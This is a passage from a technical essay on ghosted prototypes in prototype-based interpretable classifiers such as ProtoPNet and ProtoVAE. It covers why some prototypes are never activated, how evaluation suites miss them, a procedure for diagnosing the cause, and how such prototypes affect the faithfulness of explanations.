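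The diversity constraint is not enough by itself to prevent ghosting. The diversity loss had the same weight on all seven datasets, but the ghosting r rate still varied. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 make the clearest comparison, because both consist of photographs in ten classes and ProtoVAE was trained on both for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) with identical loss weights. The rate was 0 on one and 0.642 on the other.

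Besides the encoder, the amount of training may have contributed. STL-10 has 5,000 training images and CIFAR-10 has at least ten times as many, so 60 epochs gave the STL-10 model less than a tenth as many updates. ProtoVAE's prototypes are free parameters that have to move toward the data during training, and some may not have reached it before training ended. QuickDraw, with 8,000 training images, also gave its model few updates. But a third of the CelebA model's prototypes were ghosted even though it received about 25,000 updates, more than twice as many as the MNIST model.

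QuickDraw would make it easy to separate the encoder's effect from the dataset's, because Gautam and colleagues resized the drawings to 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as the MNIST digits. Training ProtoVAE on them with one of the small encoders would show whether the ResNet34 caused the ghosting.

An experiment by Blanchard and colleagues suggests that the small encoder does not always prevent ghosting. To test ProtoGMVAE, they trained it and ProtoVAE to tell odd digits from even ones on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much more common than others. Each model had 20 prototypes, and ProtoVAE used the same kind of encoder as when it avoided ghosting on ordinary MNIST. For each prototype, they counted the test images that were closer to it than to any other prototype.

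A few of ProtoVAE's prototypes attracted nearly all the images, while ProtoGMVAE's images were spread much more evenly. The vertical axis of ProtoVAE's chart runs to 7,000 images, and that of ProtoGMVAE's chart to 1,000. Dividing the 10,000 images of the full MNIST test set equally among 20 prototypes would give each one 500.

The comparison is not quite like for like, because Blanchard and colleagues used distance for ProtoVAE and the highest cluster probability for ProtoGMVAE. They also used test images and did not report a ghosting rate, so the chart is evidence that prototypes are used very unevenly, but we can't use it to count the prototypes that no training image activates. They conclude that some of ProtoVAE's prototypes lie in regions unlike any of the data. That may be true, but a low count alone doesn't establish it, since a prototype can also get no images because a close neighbour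 matches each one better.

Still, the result is directly relevant to the claim about constraints, because ProtoVAE used its prototypes badly despite its diversity loss, small encoder and images of digits. The task differed from ordinary MNIST mainly in having two classes instead of ten and an unbalanced set of digits. CelebA also has two classes. Having many classes may spread the prototypes out, because each class needs some of its own, while the diversity loss may do much less to spread them within a large and varied class. Training ProtoVAE on balanced digits, once with ten classes and once with two, would test this.

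### Why ProtoPNet scores so high despite projection

ProtoPNet's rates are the most surprising in the table, because only duplicate prototypes should be ghosted just after projection. If duplicates accounted for all the ghosting, the 50 MNIST prototypes would occupy only about 20 different positions, and the 40 CelebA prototypes about 12.

The other possible cause is further training after the last projection. Gautam and colleagues do not state when they counted, so this explanation is an inference from their training settings. ProtoPNet's ghosting rates were between 0.490 and 0.695 on the datasets where they trained it for 15 epochs (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CelebA), and between 0.156 and 0.221 where they trained it for 35 (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and QuickDraw).

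If the length of training made no difference, the four short runs would have the four highest rates by chance only one time in 35. FLINT and ProtoVAE also trained for longer on the same three datasets, but their rates show no such split. ProtoPNet is the only one of the models that uses projection during training.

Both the short and the long runs had five epochs left after their last scheduled projection. But networks usually change faster early in training, so the embeddings probably moved further between epochs 10 and 15 than between epochs 30 and 35. If a prototype coincided with an image's embedding at epoch 10, a neighbouring prototype could easily have been closer to that image by epoch 15.

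CIFAR-10 helps rule out the simpler explanation that the larger datasets had more updates in those five epochs. It has about as many images as MNIST, so it had about as many updates after the last projection, but its ghosting rate was 0.165, compared with 0.610 for MNIST. The datasets also differ in other ways, and digits may produce more duplicates than photographs.

One more projection at the end should bring the rate close to zero if training after projection is the cause, but should barely change it if duplication is. The paper's code is public, so it should be possible to repeat the MNIST run and count ghost prototypes before and after that extra projection. Until someone does, 0.610 is best treated as the rate for one training schedule and not as a property of ProtoPNet.

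### Would other evaluation methods detect ghosting?

Papers on prototype models often support their claims with something other than ghosting rates. *ProtoX-AD* (2026), which introduces a model for finding anomalies in time series, argues that the model is transparent because its classifier uses the prototypes and a second network can display them. ProtoVAE also has both features, yet 64% of its prototypes were ghosted on STL-10.

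Three published suites of measures for comparing prototype models, QuanProto, ProtoScore and ProtoPNeXt, do not count ghosted prototypes directly, though such prototypes affect some of their measures. Schlinge and colleagues used the QuanProto software library for their evaluation. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProtoScore, which is designed mainly for time series and gives a model nine scores and their average. *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024) presents ProtoPNeXt, a framework for training part-prototype networks that includes three measures of interpretability.

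| Suite | Measure | What it is based on | Effect of a ghosted prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuanProto | Global Size | Prototypes with a non-zero weight in the final layer | Counts as active if it has such a weight |
| QuanProto | Local Size | Prototypes that score above a tenth of the image's best score | Counts as active if it scores well without ever coming first |
| QuanProto | Most quality measures | The five highest-scoring prototypes for each image | Drops out if it is never in the top five |
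| ProtoScore | Input Completeness | Share of data clusters with a prototype near the centre | Cannot lower the score |
| ProtoScore | Confidence | Distance from each input to its nearest prototype | None |
| ProtoScore | Contrastivity | Average distance between prototypes | Raises the score if it is far from the others |
| ProtoScore | Covariate Complexity | How clearly each prototype belongs to one cluster | Lowers the score if it is far from all the data |
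| ProtoScore | Compactness | Number of prototypes | Lowers the score, as any prototype does |
| ProtoPNeXt | Prototype Sparsity | Number of classes relative to unique prototypes | Lowers the score, as any unique prototype does |

Global Size is the measure most likely to mislead, because it sounds like a count of the prototypes in use. For ProtoPNet on bird photographs, Schlinge and colleagues report a Global Size of 2,000 out of 2,000 in every run, which means only that each prototype kept some weight in the final layer. Local Size also counts far more prototypes as active than a ghosting count does. On average, 1,348 of the 2,000 prototypes passed its threshold for a single photograph, although only one can be the most similar.

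QuanProto's entropy measure may even give ghost prototypes good scores. The measure sorts a prototype's scores on the test images into ten bins, and low entropy is meant to show that the prototype responds only to the right class. But a prototype far from all the data would have nearly the same low score for every image, so its scores would fall into one or two bins and its entropy would be close to zero, the best possible result.

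*ProtoMask* (2025) takes its evaluation measures from QuanProto, including Global Size and the restriction to the top five prototypes, so its results have the same limitations.

ProtoScore's Input Completeness measures how well the prototypes cover the data. It uses k-means to divide the data into clusters and checks whether each has a prototype near its centre, so it doesn't detect prototypes that are far from any data. Suppose a dataset has four clusters with a prototype at the centre of each, and someone adds four more prototypes far from everything else. The ghosting rate rises from 0 to 0.5, but Input Completeness stays at its maximum of 1, Confidence doesn't change, and Contrastivity goes up. Compactness falls from 0.79 to 0.57, but it would fall by the same amount if the new prototypes were useful.

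A poor Input Completeness score doesn't imply ghosting either. Monke and colleagues tested two methods on heartbeat recordings, with four prototypes per model, and one method scored 0.00 in four of five models. No prototype in those four models was near enough to a cluster centre to count, but each could still have been the closest prototype to many recordings.

Covariate Complexity comes closest to detecting prototypes that are far from the data. It gives each prototype a silhouette score, which compares its distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next-closest cluster. A prototype far from every cluster is about equally far from several of them, so it scores close to zero. However, a ghosted prototype in the middle of a cluster, beside a near-identical prototype, would score well.

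ProtoPNeXt is more useful for duplicates. For prototypes that each cover a single patch, its sparsity formula reduces to K / P, the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes. Willard and colleagues intend P to reflect the number of unique prototypes, which also determines the ghosting rate just after projection when ghosts are counted by patch. If a network trained with 2,000 prototypes has 1,500 unique ones left, the ghosting rate is 0.25. The sparsity score for 200 bird species would rise from 0.10 to 0.13, so a reader who saw only that score would mistake the loss of unique prototypes for an improvement.

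Adding a proper count to either of the other suites would take little work. ProtoScore already assigns every data point to its nearest prototype, and QuanProto ranks all the prototypes for an image when it measures how noise changes their order. Each suite would only need to run that step on the training set and list the prototypes that never come first.

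## Finding out why a prototype is never activated

When a model measures similarity by distance, its prototypes divide the embedding space into cells, each containing the points closer to one prototype than to any other. A prototype is ghosted if no training embedding falls in its cell. Unless a prototype exactly duplicates another, its cell contains at least the prototype's own position, so some embedding could activate it, although the encoder may never produce one.

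The border between two cells lies halfway between their prototypes. An embedding z is closer to prototype p than to prototype q when

(z − m) · (p − q) > 0

where m is the midpoint between p and q. In the worked example, A2 at (3, 0) has A1 at (0, 0) on one side and B1 at (4, 0) on the other, so its cell is a strip between x = 1.5 and x = 3.5. The nearest training point, (3.6, 0), misses the strip by 0.1.

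A cell can be empty for three reasons. In the out-of-distribution case, there is no data near the prototype. B3, for example, is more than nine units from any training point. In the low-density case, there are a few examples nearby, but they all happen to be closer to other prototypes. In the crowding case, there is plenty of data nearby, but other prototypes are closer to all of it.

Gautam and colleagues name only the first two, writing that a prototype that is never activated "is either out-of-distribution or lies in an area of low density". But elsewhere they keep ghosted prototypes in their diversity measure because ghosting may be a sign of collapse, a form of crowding.

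Crowding depends on where two prototypes sit relative to the data as well as how close together they are. If a pair sits in the middle of a cluster, the border between them cuts the cluster roughly in half, so both get examples however small the gap. But if the pair sits outside the cluster, one behind the other, all the data is on the nearer prototype's side of the border and the farther one gets no examples.

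A prototype can also lose its examples to another prototype that is not a near-duplicate. If the embeddings of a class all lie at about distance r from its centre and spread evenly over hundreds of dimensions, any two of them are about 1.4r apart. A prototype in the position of a typical example is therefore about 1.4r from nearly all the others, while a prototype at the centre is only about r away and gets almost the whole class. Real embeddings spread less evenly, so the effect should be weaker.

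### When the similarity is a dot product

When similarity is measured by a dot product, a prototype may have no cell. Suppose the prototypes are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.9, 0.9), and the encoder produces only embeddings (a, b) with no negative entries. The scores are 2a, 2b and 0.9(a + b). The larger of 2a and 2b is at least a + b, so (0.9, 0.9) never has the highest score, except at (0, 0), where all three scores are zero. Even when the embedding is (0.9, 0.9) itself, that prototype scores 1.62 and the others score 1.8.

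The reason is that a dot product rewards length. It can be written as

z · p = ½ (‖z‖² + ‖p‖² − d²)

where d is the distance between z and p, and ‖p‖ is the length of p. For a given embedding, the ranking therefore depends on ‖p‖² − d². If all the prototypes have the same length, the ranking is the same as for distance and the problem disappears.

*Mochi* (Mattos and Silva, 2026) studies classifiers for graph data and proves a general result, that no embedding can make a prototype the sole winner if that prototype lies in the convex hull of the others. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them, such as the triangle with three given points as corners. A prototype in the hull is a weighted average of the others, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

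The prototype (0.9, 0.9) narrowly misses this condition, because the hull of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is the line segment between them. An embedding of (−1, −1) would activate it, with a score of −1.8 against −2 for each of the others. If embeddings can't have negative entries, a broader condition applies. A prototype can then never be the sole winner if some point in the hull of the others is at least as large in every entry, as (1, 1) is here. If no such point exists, some non-negative embedding makes the prototype the sole winner.

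One can test for this with a linear programme, a standard calculation that either finds a solution to a set of linear inequalities or proves that none exists. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, used one to look for words that a language model can never rank first. For a prototype p, the programme searches for an embedding x with

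(pᵢ − p) · x < 0 for every other prototype pᵢ

If the embeddings are non-negative, the calculation also needs the constraint that no entry of x is below zero. If the model adds a constant to each score, the inequalities must include those constants. Grivas and colleagues found the calculation slow only above about 1,000 classes, so it should be fast for 50 prototypes.

They found unreachable words in 13 of 150 models, and those models had far more words than dimensions. Prototype networks usually have far more dimensions than prototypes. Gautam and colleagues used at most 50 prototypes and 512-dimensional embeddings. With so many dimensions, each prototype is a corner of the hull unless the positions line up exactly. A lemma in *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) implies that a corner always has the highest dot product, with no ties, for some directions. The plain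 hull condition is therefore an unlikely cause of ghosting in FLINT, the one model in their comparison that uses a dot product.

The broader condition is a more serious possibility because it can hold in any number of dimensions. A half-length copy of another prototype, for example, scores lower than the original on every embedding for which the original has a positive score. Parekh and colleagues define FLINT's attributes as non-negative, but those attributes are the scores. The vectors used to compute the scores may still have negative entries, so finding out whether FLINT meets the condition requires checking the output of the preceding layer.

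A prototype that could win for some input may still never win on the actual data. Mattos and Silva give an example in 64 dimensions, although they present it as a test of the hull condition. Class A consists of two groups, centred at (−δ, 1) and (δ, 1) in the first two dimensions, and its prototype is their average, (0, 1). The prototypes of classes B and C are at (−0.6δ, −0.5) and (0.6δ, −0.5). As δ grew, the prototypes' accuracy on class A fell to 0%, while a linear classifier with adjustable weights and constants still got 80–85% right.

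With these positions, A's prototype is always 1.5 units from the convex hull of the other two, and an embedding at (0, 1) would activate it. No training example activates it because class A has no examples there. At the centre of either group, A's prototype scores 1 and the nearest competing prototype scores 0.6δ² − 0.5, so the competing prototype scores higher once δ exceeds about 1.6.

Gautam and colleagues discuss the dot product briefly, and their wording is hard to interpret. They write that if an embedding activates a prototype, the two are "aligned", and the prototype marks a direction in which the data accumulates. If nothing activates it, the data "does spread along its direction", which may represent variation within a class or noise. They may have left out a "not", or they may mean that the data spreads thinly in that direction instead of accumulating.

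They don't mention length on either reading, and the claim about alignment isn't generally true. In the example above, the embedding (0.9, 0.9) activates (2, 0), which is 45 degrees away, although another prototype points in the same direction as the embedding. An appendix also says that they multiplied the dot product by −1 so that larger values would mean greater similarity. That works for a distance, but negating a dot product would make the least similar prototype count as the most similar. The error may only be in the text, but the sign is worth checking before reusing the code.

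### Training terms that move only the nearest prototype

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet with a clustering term meant to keep prototypes near the data:

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ min_z ‖z − pⱼ‖²

Here i runs over the n training images, j over the prototypes of image i's own class, and z over the patches of that image. Because of the minimum over j, each image pulls only the nearest prototype of its class. A prototype that is never the nearest gets no pull from this term, so it has no way of becoming the nearest.

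A separation term has the same form, but with a minus sign and with j running over the prototypes of all other classes, so each image pushes away the nearest prototype of a wrong class. A prototype can therefore be pushed by other classes' images without being pulled by any image of its own class. Gautam and colleagues give the pull ten times the weight of the push, but this has no effect on a prototype that receives no pull.

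The classification loss does reach every prototype, because ProtoPNet's linear final layer uses all the scores. But this pull fades quickly with distance. If we ignore the small constant ε in the similarity formula, a small move towards the embedding raises the score at a rate of

2 / (d (d² + 1))

per unit of distance. The rate is 1 at a distance of 1, about 0.07 at a distance of 3 and 0.002 at a distance of 10. The classification loss also shrinks once the network classifies its training images confidently, and the pull shrinks with it. After that, only projection is likely to bring a stray prototype back to the data.

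In ProtoryNet, the text classifier in which Hong and co-authors found unused prototypes, even the classification loss barely affects those prototypes. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020), a retitled version of the paper, describes the model. For each sentence, the model passes on only the similarity to the activated prototype and sets the others almost exactly to zero. The loss term that keeps prototypes near sentences also uses only the nearest prototype. The data therefore have practically no influence on a prototype that no sentence activates.

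Older methods have the same problem. In competitive learning, only the unit most similar to an input learns from it, and a unit that is never the most similar to any input is called a dead unit. In k-means, a cluster that loses all its points has no average to move to, so software often gives it a new starting position. In vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, some entries can go unused. Hong and colleagues compare their model to competitive learning. Unlike a dead unit, which normally stays where it is, a ghosted prototype may keep moving because other loss terms act on it.

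A natural remedy is to let each example pull on several prototypes, with more weight on the closer ones. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) uses such weights and gives a proof sketch that the prototypes move towards the centres of their class's clusters. But the closest prototype still gets the strongest pull, so one that starts much farther away may get close to the examples slowly or not at all.

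Soft weights can't separate exact duplicates either. Under the formula in *DDCL-INCRT* (2026), two prototypes at the same point have the same weights and the same gradient, so they move together and remain duplicates. The paper nevertheless describes part of its loss as a force that pushes coinciding prototypes apart.

### Training terms that push prototypes apart

ProtoryNet has a diversity loss that depends on the distance between its two closest prototypes, d_min:

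L_div = σ(η(δ − d_min))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, δ is the intended minimum distance, and η sets how sharply the loss falls. Hong and colleagues suggest that this loss causes the ghosting. If a few prototypes are enough to cover the sentences, the surplus prototypes have to stay at least δ away from those few and end up far from all the sentences.

Some details of the training support this idea. The prototypes start on real sentences, so something must move them or let other prototypes take their place. The diversity loss keeps pushing prototypes apart after they reach the minimum distance. With δ and η both set to 1, as in the experiments, the loss is still 0.5 at a distance of 1 and 0.27 at a distance of 2. It had 100 times the weight of the term that keeps prototypes near sentences. Hong and colleagues added that term because, without it, the prototypes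 had drifted away from the sentences.

Still, they didn't test the hypothesis by training without the diversity loss. They also didn't report how far the unused prototypes were from the nearest sentences, so some may have been crowded out rather than pushed away.

The link is more explicit in PanVAE, a variant of ProtoVAE that Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2024), in *Pantypes*, designed to cover more of the variety in each class. It replaces ProtoVAE's diversity loss with a volume loss:

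L_vol = (1/K) Σₖ 1 / √det(Gₖ), with Gₖ = ΦₖᵀΦₖ

K is the number of classes, and the columns of Φₖ are the prototypes of class k. The square root of the determinant is the volume of the slanted box whose edges from the origin are these prototypes. The loss decreases as this volume increases.

The formula doesn't include the data and sets no upper limit on the volume. Doubling the length of one prototype doubles the volume and halves the loss for its class, whether or not any examples lie in that direction. Kjærsgaard and colleagues say that the loss, if weighted heavily enough, forces unneeded prototypes out of distribution. They consider this useful because it shows which prototypes can be removed. On MNIST, one of the prototypes for the digit 9 ended up out of distribution.

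When Blanchard and colleagues trained PanVAE on house numbers, some of its prototypes decoded into pure noise. These prototypes raised the measured diversity within each class from 0.0022 to 0.0265. A high diversity score can therefore be a sign of out-of-distribution prototypes.

ProtoVAE's diversity loss sets a fixed scale that doesn't depend on the data. It pushes the prototypes of a class to be perpendicular to each other, measured from their average, and at a distance of 1 from it. Vectors measured from their own average can't all be perpendicular, so the loss is lowest when every pair is √2, or about 1.4, apart. If a class spreads much more widely than that, its prototypes occupy only a small part of it, and if the class is much more compact, some prototypes may end up outside it.

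Kjærsgaard and colleagues report that multiplying the weight of ProtoVAE's diversity loss by 100 hardly changed the variety of its prototypes. This may be because a larger weight has no further effect once the prototypes have the required spacing.

ProtoVAE and PanVAE share another term, which should keep prototypes near the data. For each image, it sums a penalty over the prototypes of the image's class. The position-dependent part of each penalty is half the squared distance between the image and the prototype, which the model multiplies by the prototype's share of the total similarity. Blanchard and colleagues point out that these two factors can work against each other, because similarity falls as distance grows.

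When one of a class's prototypes is near an image, the penalty does almost nothing to pull back another that is far away. Suppose that a class has two prototypes, one at a squared distance of 1 from an image. Moving the other from a squared distance of 100 to 1,000 adds only about 0.02 to the penalty, whereas it would add 450 without the similarity weights. This weak pull may partly explain why so many of ProtoVAE's prototypes were ghosted on some datasets.

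### Class separation and surplus prototypes

A network can also move its prototypes to the edges of the data to tell the classes apart. In an experiment with odd and even digits, Blanchard and colleagues found that ProtoVAE's prototypes gathered at the far ends of the clusters. They tentatively suggest that this keeps each prototype as far as possible from the wrong class. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, which they acknowledge can distort distances.

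If they are right, a simple example shows how ghosting would follow. Suppose the embeddings of one class lie between 0 and 1 on a line, those of the other class lie below 0, and two of the first class's prototypes have moved out to 1.5 and 2. The border between their cells is at 1.75, so the prototype at 2 gets no examples.

The class may also have more prototypes than it needs. Most designs give every class the same number, although some classes vary much less than others. ProtoGMVAE, which doesn't fix the number per class, placed only 6 of its 100 prototypes among the trousers in Fashion-MNIST, whereas an equal division would have given trousers 10. Surplus prototypes make ghosting more likely when training pulls only the nearest prototype or pushes the others away. They aren't always ghosted, since k-means can usually divide even a uniform cluster into ten parts.

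### A procedure for telling the cases apart

For a model that uses distance, three measurements for each ghosted prototype are enough to tell the cases apart:

1. The distance to the nearest training embedding.
2. The distance to the 20th-nearest training embedding, as a measure of local density. The smaller it is, the denser the data.
3. The distance to the nearest other prototype.

If the model uses projection, the measurements should come from just before the last projection as well as from the finished model.

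The distances mean little by themselves, because one network's embeddings may be a hundred times more spread out than another's. The training embeddings provide a yardstick. For each one, or for a few thousand chosen at random, measure the distance to its nearest and 20th-nearest neighbours in the training set. Suppose that the medians are 1.0 and 1.6, that 99% of the embeddings have a neighbour within 2.5, and that 95% have 20 neighbours within 3.0. Four ghosted prototypes might then look like this:

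| Prototype | Nearest example | 20th-nearest example | Nearest other prototype | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 6.9 | Out-of-distribution |
| P2 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 3.0 | Low density |
| P3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.1 | Crowding by a near-duplicate |
| P4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Crowding without a near-duplicate |

P1 is farther from the data than 99% of the training examples are from one another. P2 has an example within the normal range, but its surroundings are sparser than those of 95% of the examples. P3 and P4 are in dense areas, so the examples around them must be activating other prototypes. The 99% and 95% cut-offs are chosen for convenience rather than being an established standard, and a prototype near a cut-off could reasonably go in either group.

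The figures are simple to check. The example nearest to a ghosted prototype is at least as close to some other prototype, so that other prototype can be at most twice as far from the ghosted one as the example is. For P4, the limit is 1.8. If the value in the last column of distances is above a prototype's limit, the code has a mistake or the prototype isn't ghosted.

The first two measurements are worth repeating with only the examples of the prototype's own class. A cat prototype that sits among the dogs will have many examples nearby when all classes are included, but it will be far from every example when only cats are.

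Removing the nearest other prototype from the list and counting again, without retraining, can confirm crowding. Most of the examples that activated P3's near-duplicate should then activate P3. P4 may gain only a few examples, because several prototypes surround it. If low density is the suspected cause, training on a different random part of the data would show whether such prototypes appear and disappear by chance.

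The measurements show where a prototype is. To find out how it got there, it helps to save the prototypes' positions at regular intervals during training. If P1 has hardly moved since the start, probably nothing ever pulled it. If it started among the data and moved steadily outwards, a diversity, volume or separation term is the more likely cause. The gradient of each loss term for that prototype, computed over the whole training set, shows which terms are pushing it and in what direction. The most convincing test is to retrain several times with the suspected term switched off and count the ghosted prototypes again.

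Gautam and colleagues don't report these distances, but their diversity scores give some indication of them. The score is close to 0 if each prototype is similar only to itself and 1 if all are equally similar. On the CelebA face dataset, ProtoPNet scored 0.715 and ProtoVAE 0.014, though both had many ghosted prototypes. A set of 40 prototypes would score 0.715 if each had about 13 exact copies among the others. This suggests crowding in ProtoPNet, but near-duplicates can't explain ProtoVAE's ghosting.

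Even so, ProtoPNet's prototypes may be close together only because its embeddings are. When Gautam and colleagues ran k-means on those embeddings, the new prototypes scored 0.717, but KMEx measures similarity differently, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Only the distances between prototypes relative to the spread of the data could show whether the embeddings are the reason.

For a model that uses a dot product, the linear programme comes first because it identifies any prototype that no embedding could activate. A quick test for the others is to rescale all the prototypes to the same length and recount the examples that activate each one. In the example with (2, 0) and (0, 2), rescaling turns (0.9, 0.9) into about (1.41, 1.41), and an embedding at (1, 1) now activates it. A prototype that gains examples was ghosted because it was too short. If a prototype still has none, the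 three measurements apply as before, with every prototype and embedding scaled to length 1 so that only direction matters.

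## What ghosting does to the explanation

Gautam and colleagues object to ghosting because it undermines transparency. Their argument has four steps:

1. The designers of a prototype network tell users that its predictions rest on the prototypes it displays. Chen and colleagues, for example, write that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification".
2. No training example activates some of those prototypes.
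3. The model therefore never uses them for prediction.
4. So the display gives users "a false sense of needed concepts", and they can't fully trust the link between prototypes and predictions.

The argument depends on the premise that an explanation should match what the model computes. Hoffmann and colleagues also require this, and they see no value in a description that doesn't match, however simple it is. Counting the activated prototypes is enough to decide whether step 2 holds.

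Step 3 is the weak step because activation shows only which prototype is closest, while the final layer determines whether the others affect the prediction. Of the four models that Gautam and colleagues compare, only KMEx predicts from the closest prototype alone, and it had no ghosted prototypes in the main results. The other three did, and they all end in a linear layer.

### When only the closest prototype counts

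In a nearest-prototype classifier, step 3 is true of the training data. Deleting all the ghosted prototypes at once would not change any training prediction.

A ghosted prototype can still be the closest prototype to a new input. In the earlier example, A2 at (3, 0) is ghosted. An input at (3.2, 0) is 0.2 from A2 and 0.8 from B1, so the classifier assigns it to class A. Without A2, the same input would go to class B. For an input at (8, 7), deleting the ghosted prototype B3 would change only the explanation, because the next-closest prototype, B2, is also in class B.

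The share of new inputs that will activate a ghosted prototype is roughly the number of prototypes that exactly one training example activates, divided by the number of training examples. With four such prototypes and 8,000 examples, it should be about 0.05%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which is also used for the chance that the next animal caught belongs to an unrecorded species. It assumes that new inputs resemble the training data and that the prototypes' positions don't depend on the particular training examples. Training does fit the prototypes to those examples, so the true share may be higher, and a count on held-out data is more reliable.

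Step 4 is only partly right for this kind of classifier. The full list includes more prototypes than the model needs for its training data, but the explanation of any single prediction is accurate because the prototype shown is the one that decided the class.

Whether an unused prototype makes the model less transparent depends on the definition of transparency. It doesn't violate the 2023 definition, which covers only the concepts and operations that the task involves, but it fails the condition in the ProtoVAE paper, where Gautam and colleagues require the model to use its concepts.

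### When every prototype adds to the score

With a linear final layer, how much a ghosted prototype adds to an image's score depends on its distance and its weight. Suppose that a class has three prototypes, each with a weight of 1, and that the model uses ProtoPNet's similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), with ε = 0.0001. For a typical image of the class, the scores might be as follows:

| Prototype | Squared distance d² | Similarity | Share of the class total |
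|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 1.0 | 0.693 | 53% |
| Runner-up | 1.2 | 0.606 | 46% |
| Remote prototype | 100 | 0.010 | 1% |

If the order is the same for every training image, the runner-up and the remote prototype are both ghosted. Suppose the best rival class has a total of 1.0 and the correct class wins with 1.309. Without the remote prototype, the correct class would have 1.299 and still win, but without the runner-up it would have 0.703 and lose. The ghosting rate counts both prototypes equally, although only the remote one is close to unused.

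The remote prototype also does little to distinguish images. As its squared distance rises from 90 to 110, its similarity falls only from 0.011 to 0.009, so it adds almost the same small amount to its class's score each time. ProtoPNet's final layer has no constant term, and remote prototypes can act as a weak substitute for one.

A large learned weight can increase the remote prototype's contribution. ProtoPNet's last training stage penalizes large weights only between a prototype and other classes, so the penalty doesn't stop the weight for a prototype's own class from growing. With a weight of 70, the remote prototype would contribute as much as the winner.

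A much smaller change is enough for the runner-up. With a weight of 1.2, it contributes 0.727, more than the winner's 0.693. A ghosted prototype can therefore be the largest contributor to every prediction. *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) criticises two text classifiers, proto-lm and ProtoTEx, for not accounting for this possibility. Both choose which prototypes to show by closeness alone, although their predictions depend on similarity multiplied by weight.

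Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, give an example in which lower-ranked prototypes reverse the answer. An invented ProtoPNet distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first image | Similarity, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
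| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The royal beak prototype scores highest on both images, but the model classifies the first as a royal penguin, by 115 to 47, and the second as an emperor penguin, by 137 to 115. Soria and colleagues use the example to show that an explanation with only the top prototype can mislead. They don't discuss ghosting, but if these two images were the whole training set, four of the five prototypes would be ghosted, and two of those four would have decided the second prediction.

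One remedy is to add prototypes to the explanation until it guarantees the prediction. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that adds them from most to least similar. Each prototype left out could have any score from zero up to the lowest score already listed. The explanation is complete when no combination of such scores would change the class.

For the first penguin, the royal beak and the emperor neck patch are enough to guarantee the prediction, because the other three prototypes can then score at most 3 and the royal class leads by at least 14. The second penguin needs four prototypes. In this small training set, both guaranteed explanations would include ghosted prototypes.

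Real networks often spread a prediction over far more prototypes than they display. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) tested ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, on synthetic pictures of birds. On average, 504 prototypes had non-zero importance. Most displays include only three or four, and according to Turbé and colleagues these often account for less than half of the prediction. They propose printing the share of the total score that the displayed prototypes explain. In the three-prototype example above, displaying only the winner would give a share of 0.53.

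For linear layers, then, leaving out prototypes that matter may be a more common fault than including prototypes that don't.

Other designs fall between these two kinds. Step 3 is nearly true of Hong and colleagues' text classifier, which passes on almost only the highest similarity. With a dot product, a ghosted prototype can supply a large share of the total. In the earlier dot-product example, the prototype that can never win supplies 31% for the embedding (0.9, 0.9) if the weights are equal.

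The argument therefore applies to the different cases as follows:

| Claim | Nearest-prototype classifier | Linear layer, ghosted prototype near the data | Linear layer, remote ghosted prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the prototype on training data | True | False, unless its weight is close to zero | Nearly true, unless its weight is large |
| The display suggests a concept the model doesn't need | True | True only if other prototypes could replace it | Usually true |
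| Users can't trust the link from prototype to prediction | False for single predictions | True if the display ignores the weights or leaves out large contributions | Same as for a prototype near the data |

Gautam and colleagues don't report how much the ghosted prototypes contribute to each model's scores. ProtoPNet's diversity score on CelebA suggests that its ghosted prototypes are mostly near-duplicates of activated ones. If so, they probably contribute a good deal to the model's scores and are redundant rather than unused.

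### How the display can hide a ghosted prototype

Many prototype networks display a prototype as the nearest training example. That example is always a real case, however far away it is. In the six-prototype example, a display that uses the nearest training point of each prototype's own class would look like this:

| Prototype | Training point on display | Distance | Prototype which that point activates |
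|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | A1 |
| A2 | (3.6, 0) | 0.6 | B1 |
| A3 | (0, 1.2) | 4.8 | A1 |
| B1 | (4, 1) | 1.0 | B1 |
| B2 | (6, 0) | 0 | B2 |
| B3 | (5.5, 0.5) | 9.2 | B2 |

The user sees six different, genuine examples and has no reason to suspect that half of the prototypes are ghosted. B3 looks as sound as B2, though it is 9.2 units from the example that represents it.

The last column can be used for a quick check, which is to pass each displayed training example back through the model and see which prototype it activates. If it activates the prototype it represents, that prototype passes and isn't ghosted. A ghosted prototype always fails, because no training example activates it. An activated prototype can occasionally fail too, when its nearest example is closer to a neighbouring prototype, so a failure needs to be followed by a full count of the training examples that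 activate the prototype.

Koulogeorge and colleagues studied text classifiers that display each prototype as the text of its nearest training example. They call this display unfaithful because the text plays no part in the model's computation. They measured the problem as the distance between each prototype and the embedding of its text, and for proto-lm and ProtoTEx on two datasets, that distance was above zero for every prototype.

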